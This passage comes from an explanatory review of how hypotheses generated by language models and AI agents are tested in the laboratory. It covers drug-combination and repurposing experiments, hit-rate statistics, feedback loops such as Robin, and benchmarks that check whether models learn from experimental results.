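Reserving the databases also let the team check how reliable the system's own ratings were. Those ratings, which came from the model's pairwise comparisons, rose in all 94 runs. But in DepMap, the match between drug and cancer improved between the first and last rounds for only 21 of 31 cancers. In Open Targets, the average match fell slightly in the last round while the ratings were still rising.

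The search did not use the databases, but the model may still have had access to much of what they contain. It was trained on papers about cancer genes and could retrieve more, and some of those papers may report DepMap results. Liu and colleagues accept that prior exposure may explain part of the gain. Imatinib's high score also shows that the measure rewards well-known treatments, so a high score is little evidence of novelty. *Benchmarking LLM-Generated Biological Hypotheses for Scientific Discovery*, an earlier account of the project by Chen, Lee and colleagues, adds that DepMap provides only indirect evidence about whether a proposed mechanism is correct. A cell line may die without a gene even though the drug barely affects that gene's protein, and detecting this requires testing the drug on the cells.

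## Testing hypotheses in the laboratory

Language models have made hypotheses easier to generate, but experiments are no easier to run. In September 2026, researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT published *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 637 scientists. It reports that bottlenecks are shifting to physical experiments and validation. According to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, about 44 per cent of the scientists said that their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research in the past two years, and 41 per cent had a larger backlog of untested hypotheses.

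These answers do not show that experiments hold back science as a whole. Sina's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026) reports that physical experiments and data collection were the main constraint the scientists named most often, but only 24 per cent named them, or 30 per cent in the physical sciences and engineering. The sample included social scientists and computer scientists, many of whom do no laboratory work. It came from online panels, which may attract frequent users of AI. Ideas that are not worth testing can also make a backlog grow.

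Automation has not removed the limits on laboratory testing. James Zou of Stanford University, who builds virtual laboratories run by AI, told Hall that machines can mostly automate some chemistry experiments, but that animal work is much harder to automate and automated laboratories can be prohibitively expensive. A laboratory that can run only a dozen tests should therefore choose them so that the results also indicate how far to trust the model that generated the hypotheses.

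### Designing a test of the generator

The hit rate is the share of tested hypotheses that meet a success criterion fixed in advance. Suppose a model proposes 40 additives for toughening epoxy washers, and a laboratory can test 24 additives in all.

1. **Fix the criterion.** Before the first test, write down what counts as a hit, such as "absorbs at least 30 per cent more energy than plain epoxy, averaged over five drops". If the laboratory also bends, twists and heats the washers and accepts a success in any of the four tests, a useless additive gets four chances to pass by luck.
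2. **Include controls.** Rubber particles are a good positive control because engineers know that they toughen epoxy. Plain epoxy is the negative control. If the rubber fails, something is wrong with the test, and the failures of the other additives mean little.
3. **Add a comparison arm.** Test eight of the model's additives, eight that an engineer picks and eight drawn at random from a supplier's catalogue. Label the washers with codes so that whoever drops the weight does not know their source. A hit rate of 50 per cent is unimpressive if half of the catalogue works.
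4. **Record every candidate.** For each of the 32 proposals that nobody tests, note who discarded it and why.

With eight tests per arm, a laboratory can detect only very large differences. It would need about 58 tests per arm to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between a source with a hit rate of 50 per cent and one with a hit rate of 25 per cent. Several laboratories could reach that number by using the same criterion and pooling their records.

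### GPT-4's drug pairs for breast cancer

In *Scientific hypothesis generation by large language models*, Abdel-Rehim, Zenil and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 for pairs of existing drugs that would kill MCF7 cells, a widely used line of breast cancer cells, but spare MCF10A, a line of non-cancerous breast cells. The drugs had to be affordable and preferably approved in the United States, and each pair was supposed to work better than either drug alone. GPT-4 proposed 12 pairs, all of drugs for other conditions, such as high cholesterol and parasitic worms. The team found none of the pairs in the cancer literature, although other researchers had tried several of the single drugs on MCF7.

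The team tested all 12 pairs, so the hit rate was not affected by experts choosing among them. For each pair, they measured the combined effect over a grid of doses and subtracted the effect of the stronger drug alone. The average difference is the highest-single-agent score, and a positive score means the second drug increased the effect on average. GPT-4 also chose two positive and two negative controls.

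| Pair | Role | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itraconazole + atenolol | Proposal | 4.83 | |
| Simvastatin + disulfiram | Proposal | 3.29 | 4.75 |
| Dipyridamole + mebendazole | Proposal | 2.49 | 1.10 |
| Doxorubicin + cyclophosphamide | Positive control | 1.02 | |
| Furosemide + mebendazole | Proposal | 0.72 | |
| Disulfiram + hydroxychloroquine | Proposal | 0.60 | 1.08 |
| Seven other pairs | Proposals | −1.36 to −4.84 | |
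| Fulvestrant + palbociclib | Positive control | −2.59 | |
| Allopurinol + omeprazole | Negative control | −3.85 | |
| Diphenhydramine + cetirizine | Negative control | −9.25 | |
| Disulfiram + fulvestrant | New proposal | | 1.81 |
| Disulfiram + quinacrine | New proposal | | 1.53 |
| Mebendazole + quinacrine | New proposal | | 0.56 |
| Disulfiram + mebendazole | New proposal | | −2.49 |

Three of the 12 proposals scored higher than both positive controls, but the controls were weak. The better one paired doxorubicin with cyclophosphamide, which works only after liver enzymes convert it. Cyclophosphamide alone had no significant effect on MCF7 breast cells in a dish, so the pair should score close to zero. The other control scored lower than nine of the proposals. GPT-4 had picked treatments that work in patients, but the test needed pairs already known to reinforce each other in a dish.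 Abdel-Rehim and colleagues concede that it might have been wiser to choose the controls themselves.

The synergy in these hits also looks small. According to the documentation for SynergyFinder, which calculated the scores, a score between −10 and 10 means that two drugs' effects are probably just additive. All the scores in the table fall in that range, although simvastatin and disulfiram reached 10.58 in their best block of doses. The team retested three pairs, and their scores all stayed positive and moved by less than 1.5 points, so these small effects are probably real. The team did not retest the top pair, itraconazole and atenolol.

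GPT-4's explanation for the top pair, that itraconazole would disrupt the cells' membranes, was wrong. This antifungal drug damages membranes by blocking the production of ergosterol, which human cells do not make. When the team asked directly, GPT-4 correctly answered that mammalian cells do not produce ergosterol. Its explanation for another pair relied on a reduction in stomach acid, which has no role in breast cells grown in a dish. A positive result therefore supports the prediction that a pair works but not the proposed mechanism, which must be tested separately.

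For the second round, the team gave GPT-4 a summary of the results and allowed it to use drugs from the positive controls. Three of its four new pairs had positive scores. This 75 per cent rate is not directly comparable with the first round's 25 per cent because the two figures are based on different criteria.

| Criterion | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Score above zero | 5 of 12 | 3 of 4 |
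| Score above the best first-round control (1.02) | 3 of 12 | 2 of 4 |

The second round did better under either criterion. But if the feedback had made no difference, the second round would still have produced at least three of the eight positive scores about 28 per cent of the time. The team then asked for a third set of three pairs, which they did not test. It included celecoxib with quinacrine, which had already failed in the first round.

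### What 3 hits out of 12 can show

A small sample is compatible with a wide range of true hit rates. The exact 95 per cent confidence interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, gives the limits of that range. For 3 hits in 12 tests, the lower limit is the rate *p* at which three or more hits would occur only 2.5 per cent of the time:

Σ C(12, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(12 − *k*) = 0.025, with *k* running from 3 to 12.

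Here C(12, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* of the 12 tests. The solution, about 5.5 per cent, is the lower limit. The upper limit, about 57 per cent, is the rate at which three or fewer hits would occur 2.5 per cent of the time. The second round had 3 hits in 4 tests, which gives an interval of 19 to 99 per cent.

If the true hit rate is 25 per cent, a laboratory needs eight tests for a 90 per cent chance of at least one hit, but if the rate is 5.5 per cent, it needs 41. Twelve tests are too few to establish which number the laboratory should budget for.

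The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent, but disulfiram was in four of the 12 first-round pairs, so one bad batch could have spoiled a third of the results. The real uncertainty is therefore somewhat larger than the interval suggests, and no such interval accounts for errors caused by a badly chosen control.

### Co-Scientist's leukaemia drugs

Gottweis and colleagues tested Co-Scientist's proposals on acute myeloid leukaemia, a fast-growing blood cancer. Oncologists reviewed 30 of its top-ranked candidates and chose five, looking for drugs that act on several disease pathways and already had some evidence relevant to this leukaemia. Three of the five inhibited leukaemia cells (binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin), and two did not (pravastatin and dimethyl fumarate).

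The two statins, cerivastatin and pravastatin, block the same enzyme, but pravastatin enters most cells outside the liver poorly, which may explain why it failed. A hypothesis that names only the target would not account for this difference.

For a second set, the team asked the system for drugs with no preclinical evidence of working against this leukaemia and gave it no expert feedback while it worked. Experts then chose three of the proposed drugs to test, and one of them, KIRA6, was active. The team measured its IC₅₀, the concentration that halves the cells' growth or survival, in four leukaemia lines and in TK6, a line of non-cancerous blood cells.

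| Cell line | IC₅₀ of KIRA6 (nanomolar) | Sensitivity compared with TK6 |
|---|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukaemia) | 10 | 18 times higher |
| NOMO-1 (leukaemia) | 144 | 1.25 times higher |
| TK6 (control) | 180 | |
| HL-60 (leukaemia) | 870 | 4.8 times lower |
| MOLM-13 (leukaemia) | 1,750 | 9.7 times lower |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasise the 18-fold difference for KG-1a and suggest that KIRA6 may work best against leukaemias of primitive, stem-like cells. This is a reasonable hypothesis to test next, but it is based on the best of four results. In two of the leukaemia lines, a dose high enough to halve the cancer cells would harm the control cells more. No regulator has approved KIRA6, a research compound, so it also lacks the safety record that makes repurposing attractive.

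The two drugs that failed, nanvuranlat and leflunomide, may have been given a harder test. Gottweis and colleagues report that they had little effect on MOLM-13, the cell line that was also least sensitive to KIRA6. A fair hit rate requires testing every candidate on the same lines. The criterion for success should also specify how many lines a drug must work in, and how much more it must harm the leukaemia cells than the control cells.

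Three of the five proposals with earlier evidence succeeded, compared with one of the three without it. It is plausible that proposals without earlier evidence fail more often, but these samples are too small to show it. If earlier evidence made no difference, the first group would still do at least this well half the time.

The team also tested seven combinations. In MOLM-13 the results were mostly synergistic, while in KG-1a some combinations were synergistic and others antagonistic, meaning that the drugs weakened each other. For one pair, the team used the combination index,

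CI = *a*/*A* + *b*/*B*,

where *a* and *b* are the doses that together produce a given effect, and *A* and *B* are the doses of each drug that produce it alone. Suppose 10 units of the first drug or 40 of the second would halve the cells. If 3 units of the first and 8 of the second halve them together, the index is 3/10 + 8/40 = 0.5. Anything below 1 counts as synergy.

This index is a stricter measure than the highest-single-agent score used in the breast cancer study. Combining a drug with itself would give an index of exactly 1, but usually a positive highest-single-agent score, because a double dose kills more cells than a single one. The two studies' rates of synergy are therefore not comparable.

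The 2,300 approved drugs on Co-Scientist's list form about 2.6 million pairs and 2 billion triples, even before accounting for doses. Testing combinations at random is therefore impractical, and this is a good reason to use a model to suggest them. But the seven combinations were tested without a comparison arm, so the results cannot show whether Co-Scientist's choices are better than an oncologist's, or better than chance.

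### How expert selection changes a hit rate

The leukaemia result of 3 out of 5 measures how well Co-Scientist and the oncologists did together, so it is the relevant figure for a hospital that plans to work the same way. The share of the system's 30 candidates that were good could be anywhere from 10 per cent (3 out of 30), if all 25 untested drugs would have failed, to 93 per cent (28 out of 30), if all of them would have worked.

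Experts probably raise the hit rate, since they discard proposals with obvious faults and favour drugs with supporting evidence. They could also lower it by rejecting good ideas that seem strange. The experiment would have distinguished these possibilities if the team had also tested five drugs drawn at random from the other 25. Suppose one of those five had worked. The best estimate for the untested pool would be 20 per cent, or 5 of the 25 drugs, and the estimate for the whole list would be

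(3 + 5) / 30 ≈ 27 per cent.

The oncologists would then have raised the hit rate from 27 to 60 per cent. This estimate would be rough, with only five tests in each group, but it would separate the experts' contribution from the system's.

The experts also saw only the 30 candidates that Co-Scientist ranked highest, so even a random sample of them would not represent everything the system generates.

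### Liver fibrosis and a comparison with a scientist

Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, made a small comparison between drug targets suggested by Co-Scientist and targets chosen by a researcher. The team asked Co-Scientist which proteins that regulate gene activity might drive liver fibrosis, which is scarring caused by long-term damage, and tested drugs against three of its suggestions. Gary Peltz, a member of the team, chose two other proteins after reading the literature.

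The team tested the drugs on organoids, tiny pieces of liver-like tissue grown from human stem cells. A signalling protein, TGFβ, triggered the scarring, and a fluorescent label marked the cells that produce collagen, the main material of scars. For positive controls, the team used three types of drug that it already knew prevented scarring. All three worked, so the failures in this study are more informative than those in the breast cancer study.

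Drugs against two of Co-Scientist's three targets, including the approved cancer drug vorinostat, prevented scarring without harming the organoids. The drug against the third target failed and was toxic, and the drugs against Peltz's two targets did not reduce scarring. If exactly two of the five targets would work regardless of who chose them, both would be among Co-Scientist's three 30 per cent of the time by chance. The result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the system chooses better than a scientist, especially since it was compared with only one. Experts had also selected Co-Scientist's three targets from its top-ranked hypotheses, according to Gottweis and colleagues.

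Drugs against one of Peltz's targets had already reduced fibrosis in two mouse models. Either the mouse results do not apply to human liver, or the organoids lack something the drugs need to work. For example, the organoids contain no immune cells, which are important in many liver diseases. Vorinostat also had earlier support, including reduced fibrosis in rodents, so the experiment added evidence for an existing idea.

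Google DeepMind's *Uncovering repurposed medicines to fight liver fibrosis* (2026) highlights that vorinostat blocked 91 per cent of "a damage response that can drive liver scarring". The figure refers to changes in how cells package their DNA, not to scar tissue. Drugs against Co-Scientist's other successful target prevented scarring, even though one of them reduced these changes by only 43 per cent, so the percentage is a poor guide to a drug's benefit. The team also added the drugs at the same time as TGFβ. This tests whether a drug prevents scarring, but most patients would need one that stops or reverses scarring already under way.

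The hit rates from all three projects have wide intervals:

| Test | Hits | 95% interval | Who chose what to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first round (above both positive controls) | 3 of 12 | 5–57% | Nobody, all were tested |
| GPT-4, second round (above zero) | 3 of 4 | 19–99% | Nobody, all were tested |
| Co-Scientist, leukaemia, first set | 3 of 5 | 15–95% | Oncologists, from 30 |
| Co-Scientist, leukaemia, second set | 1 of 3 | 1–91% | Experts |
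| Co-Scientist, liver targets | 2 of 3 | 9–99% | Experts |
| Peltz, liver targets | 0 of 2 | 0–84% | Peltz |

The intervals overlap too much to rank the systems from the table. Even with larger samples, the rows would not be comparable, because testing whether a pair of drugs beats a control on a synergy score is different from testing whether a single drug kills leukaemia cells.

### From cell lines to patients

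Drugs that inhibit leukaemia cells in the laboratory, such as binimetinib, can still do little for patients. In Gottweis and colleagues' experiments, binimetinib's IC₅₀ was as low as 2 nanomolar in three of the four leukaemia lines and much higher in the control cells. But they acknowledge that it had limited efficacy in an earlier phase II trial of the drug alone in heavily treated patients whose leukaemia had RAS mutations.

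Binimetinib can reach its target in the body. *A phase 1 dose-escalation and expansion study of binimetinib (MEK162)* reports that the drug blocked the intended pathway in skin samples from patients with solid tumours. But the investigators had to reduce the dose from 60 to 45 milligrams twice a day, partly because of eye damage. Researchers can give cells in a dish doses that patients could not tolerate. A cell line also descends from a single patient's cancer, while the patients in the leukaemia trial had cancers that had already survived other treatments. Gottweis and colleagues add that the tissue around a cancer can help it resist a drug, and they describe their own experiments as a first check that cannot replace preclinical and clinical studies.

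Co-Scientist proposed binimetinib for untreated leukaemia patients, suggesting it might make their cancer more sensitive to chemotherapy. Parts of this idea had precedents. The National Cancer Institute lists a binimetinib trial whose aims included treating older, newly diagnosed patients with certain mutations. Another trial, described in Stanford Health Care's *MEK Inhibitor MEK162, Idarubicin, and Cytarabine in Treating Patients*, combined the drug with chemotherapy after other treatments had failed. Co-Scientist's proposal differed by including newly diagnosed patients regardless of their mutations.

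Gottweis and colleagues later gave the system detailed clinical information and asked which patients binimetinib would suit best. Its answer was frail patients who had already had many treatments, because binimetinib avoids a dangerous interaction with common antifungal drugs. The researchers call this a success, but avoiding the interaction makes the drug safer to give, not more effective, and heavily treated patients are the group in which it had shown little benefit. More experiments on the same cell lines could not settle which group would benefit. Testing the benefit for newly diagnosed patients would require a trial that randomly assigns them to chemotherapy with or without binimetinib.

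## Feeding experimental results back

In a validation loop, the results of checks or experiments change the next hypotheses. Suppose a laboratory drops a weight on an epoxy washer full of parallel ceramic platelets. One turn of the loop has four steps.

1. **Result.** The washer cracks at half the energy that a washer with random platelets absorbs.
2. **Interpretation.** The resin had set properly and the weight fell straight, so the fault lies in the material and not in the test.
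3. **Revised belief.** Cracks probably run easily between parallel platelets, which counts against every design with platelets in a single direction.
4. **Next experiment.** Cast a washer in layers whose platelets point in alternating directions. It should stop cracks if the explanation is right.

An agent can fail at any of these steps, and a final success does not show that the experimental results led to it. For instance, GPT-4's second round of breast cancer drug pairs did better than its first, but chance could explain the difference. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik and colleagues (2026) describe the loop from hypothesis to revised hypothesis as "still often anecdotal".

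### Robin's search for a drug for macular degeneration

The best-known system in biology that feeds experimental results back into hypothesis generation is Robin, from the non-profit FutureHouse. It combines two agents that search the literature, Crow and Falcon, with a third, Finch, which analyses data. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) prompted the system with the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness.

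Robin first used 151 papers to propose ten mechanisms of the disease, each with a laboratory test. An LLM judge compared the proposals in pairs and ranked one about the retinal pigment epithelium first. The cells of this layer behind the retina swallow the worn-out tips of light-sensitive cells. This process, called phagocytosis, works less well in patients, so Robin proposed looking for drugs that increase it. It then searched about 400 more papers and listed 30 existing drugs, which the judge also ranked.

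The team tested the top five candidates on retinal cells, using beads that glow once a cell has swallowed them. Finch's analysis of the readings showed that one drug, Y-27632, increased phagocytosis. The drug blocks rho kinase, an enzyme that helps control a cell's internal skeleton.

Robin then suggested RNA sequencing, which measures how active each gene is, to find out what else Y-27632 does to the cells. The activity of ABCA1, a gene for a pump that removes fats from cells, had tripled. The increase is interesting because fatty deposits build up under the retina in this disease. But the treated cells had also swallowed more beads, and Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that anything that increases phagocytosis might also raise ABCA1 activity. Sequencing cells that had received the drug but no beads would help to show whether the increase came from the drug itself or from the extra phagocytosis.

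For the second round, Robin proposed more drugs and the team tested ten. The best was ripasudil, another rho kinase inhibitor, which doctors in Japan already use to treat glaucoma. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system based this second list on the first drug tests. The revised hypothesis was therefore probably just that if one rho kinase inhibitor works, others may too.

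The size of ripasudil's effect is uncertain. Finch calculated that phagocytosis rose 7.5-fold, while a person analysing the same experiment found a 1.75-fold rise. Analysts have to choose which cells to count and which to discard as debris, and Ghareeb and colleagues note that Finch's results can vary between runs on identical data. Phagocytosis rose in both analyses, but a loop that chooses its next drugs by the size of the effect could choose different ones depending on who did the analysis.

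### People's part in the work and the dispute over novelty

The Robin preprint shows that people made at least one important experimental choice, although Rodriques and colleagues write that Robin made them all autonomously. Robin had suggested feeding the retinal cells fragments of light-sensitive cells, but the team used beads because they were easier to get. Retinal cells recognise the fragments through particular receptors, which beads may not engage, so a drug that helps cells swallow beads may help less in the eye. People also turned Robin's outlines into protocols, did the laboratory work and wrote the prompts for Finch, which depends heavily on expert prompting.

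The preprint reports five drugs for the first round, but the announcement reports ten, so readers cannot calculate a hit rate with confidence.

Critics questioned whether the idea was new. In Tran's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, the neuroscientist Konrad Kording says that anyone in the field would have recognised it as a meaningful hypothesis. FutureHouse replied that, to its knowledge, nobody had proposed rho kinase inhibitors for the dry form of the disease. Each side is right about part of the claim.

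| Part of the claim | Nearest earlier work | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| Look for drugs that increase phagocytosis in human retinal cells | Schreiter, Vafia and colleagues (2020), in *A Human Retinal Pigment Epithelium-Based Screening Platform* | Nothing |
| Y-27632 increases it | A paper that Robin retrieved | Nothing |
| Rho kinase inhibitors treat macular degeneration | Proposals for the wet form, in which blood vessels grow into the retina | The dry form |
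| Ripasudil treats the dry form | Its use against glaucoma | The use |

Like Swanson, Robin connected published findings. In a May 2026 update, when *Nature* published the work, FutureHouse reports that Robin later proposed KL001, a compound that acts on the cells' daily rhythm and that nobody had suggested for this disease. This proposal has a stronger claim to novelty, but no human has ever taken KL001, whereas ripasudil has a safety record in the eye.

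Nobody has reported running Robin's second round without the first round's results. Y-27632 was already on the first list, so Robin might have suggested ripasudil even if the team had tested nothing.

### Laboratories without people at the bench

In other loops, machines do the experiments. At Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, Ross King's group has connected language models and automated reasoning to Eve, the successor to the robot scientist Adam. Wik (2026) reports in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* that the system starts from the yeast genome, a description of yeast metabolism and earlier studies. It then identifies questions, recommends experiments, evaluates the outcomes and refines its model of the cell. The announcement is based on *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge*, a paper in the *Journal of the Royal Society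 Interface*. King says people remain essential for setting priorities and interpreting the wider significance of a result.

A robotic laboratory can also run far more tests than Robin's team did. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes a loop with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, in which GPT-5 designed mixtures for making proteins outside living cells. Production costs fell by 40 per cent. DeepTech's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026) reports that the loop tried more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds. With that many tests, a standard optimisation program might also have found a cheaper mixture, so the result is stronger evidence for the whole set-up than for GPT-5's reasoning.

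### Reading the data

A loop that runs without people depends on how well the model reads raw results. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) introduces BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine tasks. OpenAI wanted tasks with failed experiments and ambiguous images, because scientific papers usually show the clearest images. According to DeepTech, the tasks include gels, instrument readings and plates of bacterial colonies. GPT-6 Astra scored 66.7 per cent, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 43.8 per cent.

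This is fast progress, but some of the remaining errors would do harm if the results were used to plan further experiments. In one task, Astra correctly distinguished two band patterns on a gel but matched them to the wrong samples, so it picked the wrong colony. In a laboratory, every later experiment would use the wrong bacteria. Astra also miscounted the colonies on a plate by about 12 per cent, which would matter less in most projects.

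A correct reading can also mislead if the equipment has changed. Another test that DeepTech describes, AI Scientists' Last Exam, connected seven models to real automated laboratories for 4,079 experiments. In some runs, the equipment began to dispense slightly wrong volumes without the models being told. The models got back to their target in 12 of 20 such runs. Claude repeated an old recipe, got a different result and correctly concluded that something had changed. But it kept mixing data from before and after the change, and recovered only in the last round. Kimi noticed the same kind of inconsistency but wrongly attributed it to noise.

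### Choosing the next experiment

Models seem to be worse at choosing experiments than at explaining them. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested five agents on 20 decisions from real laboratory records, giving them only the evidence that existed at the time. The agents met 47 per cent of the criteria for identifying what something was, but 21 per cent of those for choosing, committing or ranking. None of the agents met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

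In one task, a compound killed cells and also strongly activated NF-κB, a set of proteins that switches on genes under stress. Nobody had tested whether this activation caused the deaths or only accompanied them. Four of the five agents designed a suitable test but ranked it second.

Blocking NF-κB belonged before measuring it again because either result would substantially change what the laboratory believes. Suppose the laboratory thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that NF-κB is the cause, which is odds of 2:3. Measuring NF-κB again might give a positive result 95 per cent of the time if it is the cause and 90 per cent if it is not. A positive result would multiply the odds by 0.95 / 0.90 ≈ 1.06, raising the probability to only 41 per cent. Blocking NF-κB might save the cells 80 per cent of the time if it is the cause and 10 per cent if it is not. If the cells survive, the odds are multiplied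 by 0.8 / 0.1 = 8 and the probability rises to 84 per cent. If they die, it drops to about 13 per cent.

When Reilly and colleagues added a sentence telling GPT-6 Astra to rank first the experiment that could distinguish a cause from a mere correlate, its score on this task rose from 20 to 75 per cent. Users can add the same sentence to any prompt. The overall scores call for more caution because each agent ran only once per task, the answer key was the laboratory's own decision, which may not have been the best one, and the company behind the test sells similar data to AI developers.

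### Do models learn from results?

A model may choose good experiments because it learnt from earlier ones or because it already knew the field. To distinguish between these explanations, Gupta, Hartford and Liu (*LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, 2025) gave models false results.

The test used five finished experiments in which biologists had switched off more than 18,000 genes one at a time. In each, several hundred genes were hits, meaning that switching them off had a large effect on the cells. A model picked 128 genes per round for five rounds, and a program looked up the result for each gene. In one group of runs, the model saw the true results. In the other, the program shuffled the results among the genes, so the model saw realistic numbers attached to the wrong names. The score for both groups counted the true hits among the model's picks. The table gives the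 average across the five experiments.

| Model | Hits with true results | Hits with shuffled results |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53 | 54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37 | 39 |
| Qwen2 7B | 28 | 30 |

Shuffling the feedback did not reduce performance, and Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models ignored the feedback. The lack of a drop is not very surprising for the two small models, because they did little or no better than picking 640 genes at random, which would find about 31 hits. Claude clearly did better than chance, apparently from prior knowledge alone.

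In the tests by Gupta and colleagues, classical statistical methods beat the small language models on most of the datasets, but Claude found more hits than any classical method on three of the five. The paper's claim that classical methods consistently beat the language models is therefore too broad.

Two studies from 2026 reached a different conclusion. Wainrib and colleagues also shuffled the results of a real CRISPR gene-editing screen, and *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) reports that shuffling removed the gain from feedback. *Biology-in-the-loop* (Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues, 2026) withheld the results instead. Its test, AssayBench-Loop, runs ten rounds of 100 genes on each of 20 CRISPR screens. The score is the number of hits divided by the number expected from random picking.

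| Model | Without results | With results |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.38 | 4.71 |
| GLM-5.1 | 3.65 | 4.00 |

Both models did better when given experimental results, by 8 and 10 per cent, but they kept most of their advantage over chance without them. Gemini scored 4.71 with results and 4.38 without, where chance is 1, so feedback accounts for about 9 per cent of its advantage.

### Why the answers differ

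Withholding results and shuffling them measure slightly different things. A model that relies on its results should do worse with false ones than with none, because false results lead it to choose the wrong genes. Shuffling should therefore cause a larger drop in performance than withholding, so the choice of method cannot explain why Gupta and colleagues found no drop.

The number of rounds may explain part of the difference between the studies. No model has any results in the first round, so models could use feedback in only four rounds of the earlier study, compared with nine in AssayBench-Loop. The earlier study was also small. Across its five datasets, Claude found on average one fewer hit with true results, with a 95 per cent interval from about five fewer to three more. An 8 per cent gain would have been about four more hits, just outside that interval, but the gain over four rounds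 would probably have been smaller, and the study could have missed it.

The models also differ in age. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.1 are much newer. The most plausible reading is that older models made little or no use of experimental results and that newer ones make some.

AssayBench-Loop may understate the benefit of feedback. Its test screens are published, so the models' training data may include some of the hits, which would leave less for feedback to add. Prior knowledge would help less in an unpublished project, and feedback could matter more.

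Edwards and colleagues also trained a small network, AssayFormer, on 1,349 earlier screens specifically to use experimental results. Part of its training rewarded it only for hits that it would not have found without those results. On its own it scored 4.83, about the same as the best language model. When a language model picked the genes for the first three rounds and AssayFormer for the other seven, the score rose to 5.67. A laboratory that runs many similar experiments could likewise use a language model for the first guesses and switch to a statistical method once it has enough results.

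### New candidates or repeat measurements

Real measurements contain noise, and the two gene tests did not let models repeat a measurement. Suppose washer A truly absorbs 8.0 joules and washer B 7.5, and each reading has a typical error of 7.3 per cent. After one test of each, B will look better than A about 27 per cent of the time. Averaging four tests of each lowers this to about 11 per cent, but takes six more tests, which could have gone to new designs.

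Karim and Keon measured how models handle this trade-off. In their simulation, a model searches 160,000 four-letter codes, which stand for protein variants, using 60 measurements over 15 rounds. At the end it names one code and is scored on that code's true value. The simulation used an artificial set of values, called the grid, and real data from two proteins, with the names of the amino acids scrambled so that no model could answer from memory. The best possible pick has a value of 8.76 in every case. The table compares five models with a simple rule that mostly tries small changes to its best code so far, both on the grid and on one of the proteins, GB1.

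| | Re-tests, grid | Final pick, grid | Re-tests, GB1 | Final pick, GB1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 92% | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 96% | 0.84 |
| Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 63% | 4.78 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 19% | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 11% | 4.90 |
| Simple rule | 24% | 7.87 | 1% | 6.09 |

On the grid, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro ended up with almost equally good picks. Flash measured few codes but chose well among them, while Pro measured many but often chose one that had a single lucky reading. Measuring too few codes and relying on one lucky reading need different remedies, but the final answer alone doesn't show which happened. The simple rule had a small advantage because Karim and Keon chose its number of re-tests after seeing which number worked best.

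The models that re-tested too much lacked ideas for new codes to try. Most codes represent proteins that do not work, and the program rejected orders for them, while a code that had worked once was always safe to order again. On GB1, DeepSeek tried an average of only 2.4 different codes per campaign. Giving the models a summary of past readings barely changed the amount of re-testing, but giving them a list of ten promising untried codes reduced it sharply. On GB1, the list also raised the final picks of Flash and DeepSeek by more than three points.

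Gemini 3.1 Pro had the opposite problem. By its last round it had dozens of codes with one reading each, so using that round to re-test the leading codes recovered only about a quarter of what it lost by picking the wrong one. Karim and Keon recommend re-testing a leading candidate in every round. The agents had no tools and no notes of their own, so an agent with a statistics program might divide its budget better.

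### Loops that run in code

Feedback is much cheaper when the experiment is a computer program. Si and colleagues had agents propose and implement ideas for training small language models, and compared two ways of using the results. In evolutionary search, the program keeps the ideas that worked best and prompts the model for new ones based on them. In reinforcement learning, it adjusts the model's weights to make ideas like the successful ones more likely.

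Search beat the standard training methods on both tasks within ten rounds, although the models tended to stop finding improvements early on. Reinforcement learning raised the average result but not the best one, because the model converged on simple ideas.

Reinforcement learning rewards the average result, so it can favour safe ideas over bold ones. Suppose a safe idea always improves a score by 1 point, while a bold one improves it by 10 points one time in 20 and otherwise does nothing. The bold idea gains only 0.5 points on average, so reinforcement learning favours the safe one. But 100 attempts at bold ideas would almost certainly produce at least one 10-point gain, and a researcher needs only one. Search keeps the best result even if most other attempts fail. A laboratory that trains a model on its own results could therefore end up with a model whose proposals succeed more often but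 are more cautious.

### Picking the best result afterwards

When a search keeps the best of several results, that result's score is likely to be inflated by luck. Suppose five versions of a program are all right 70 per cent of the time, and an agent tests each on 200 examples. The best of the five will score about 74 per cent on average. An agent that reports this score will overstate the program's accuracy by about 4 percentage points on average.

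In *The more you automate, the less you see*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) tested whether this happens in two systems that carry out and write up machine-learning research, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They gave each system sets of five finished projects to choose from. The training and validation scores, which should determine the choice, stayed the same in every trial. In half of the trials, they reversed the scores on the final test data, so that the worst project appeared to do best. In those trials, Agent Laboratory chose the best project 43.5 per cent of the time instead of 78.5 per cent, and The AI Scientist v2 chose the worst one nearly half of the time. Both systems use the final test score to rank projects, so developers could fix this by removing it from the ranking formula.

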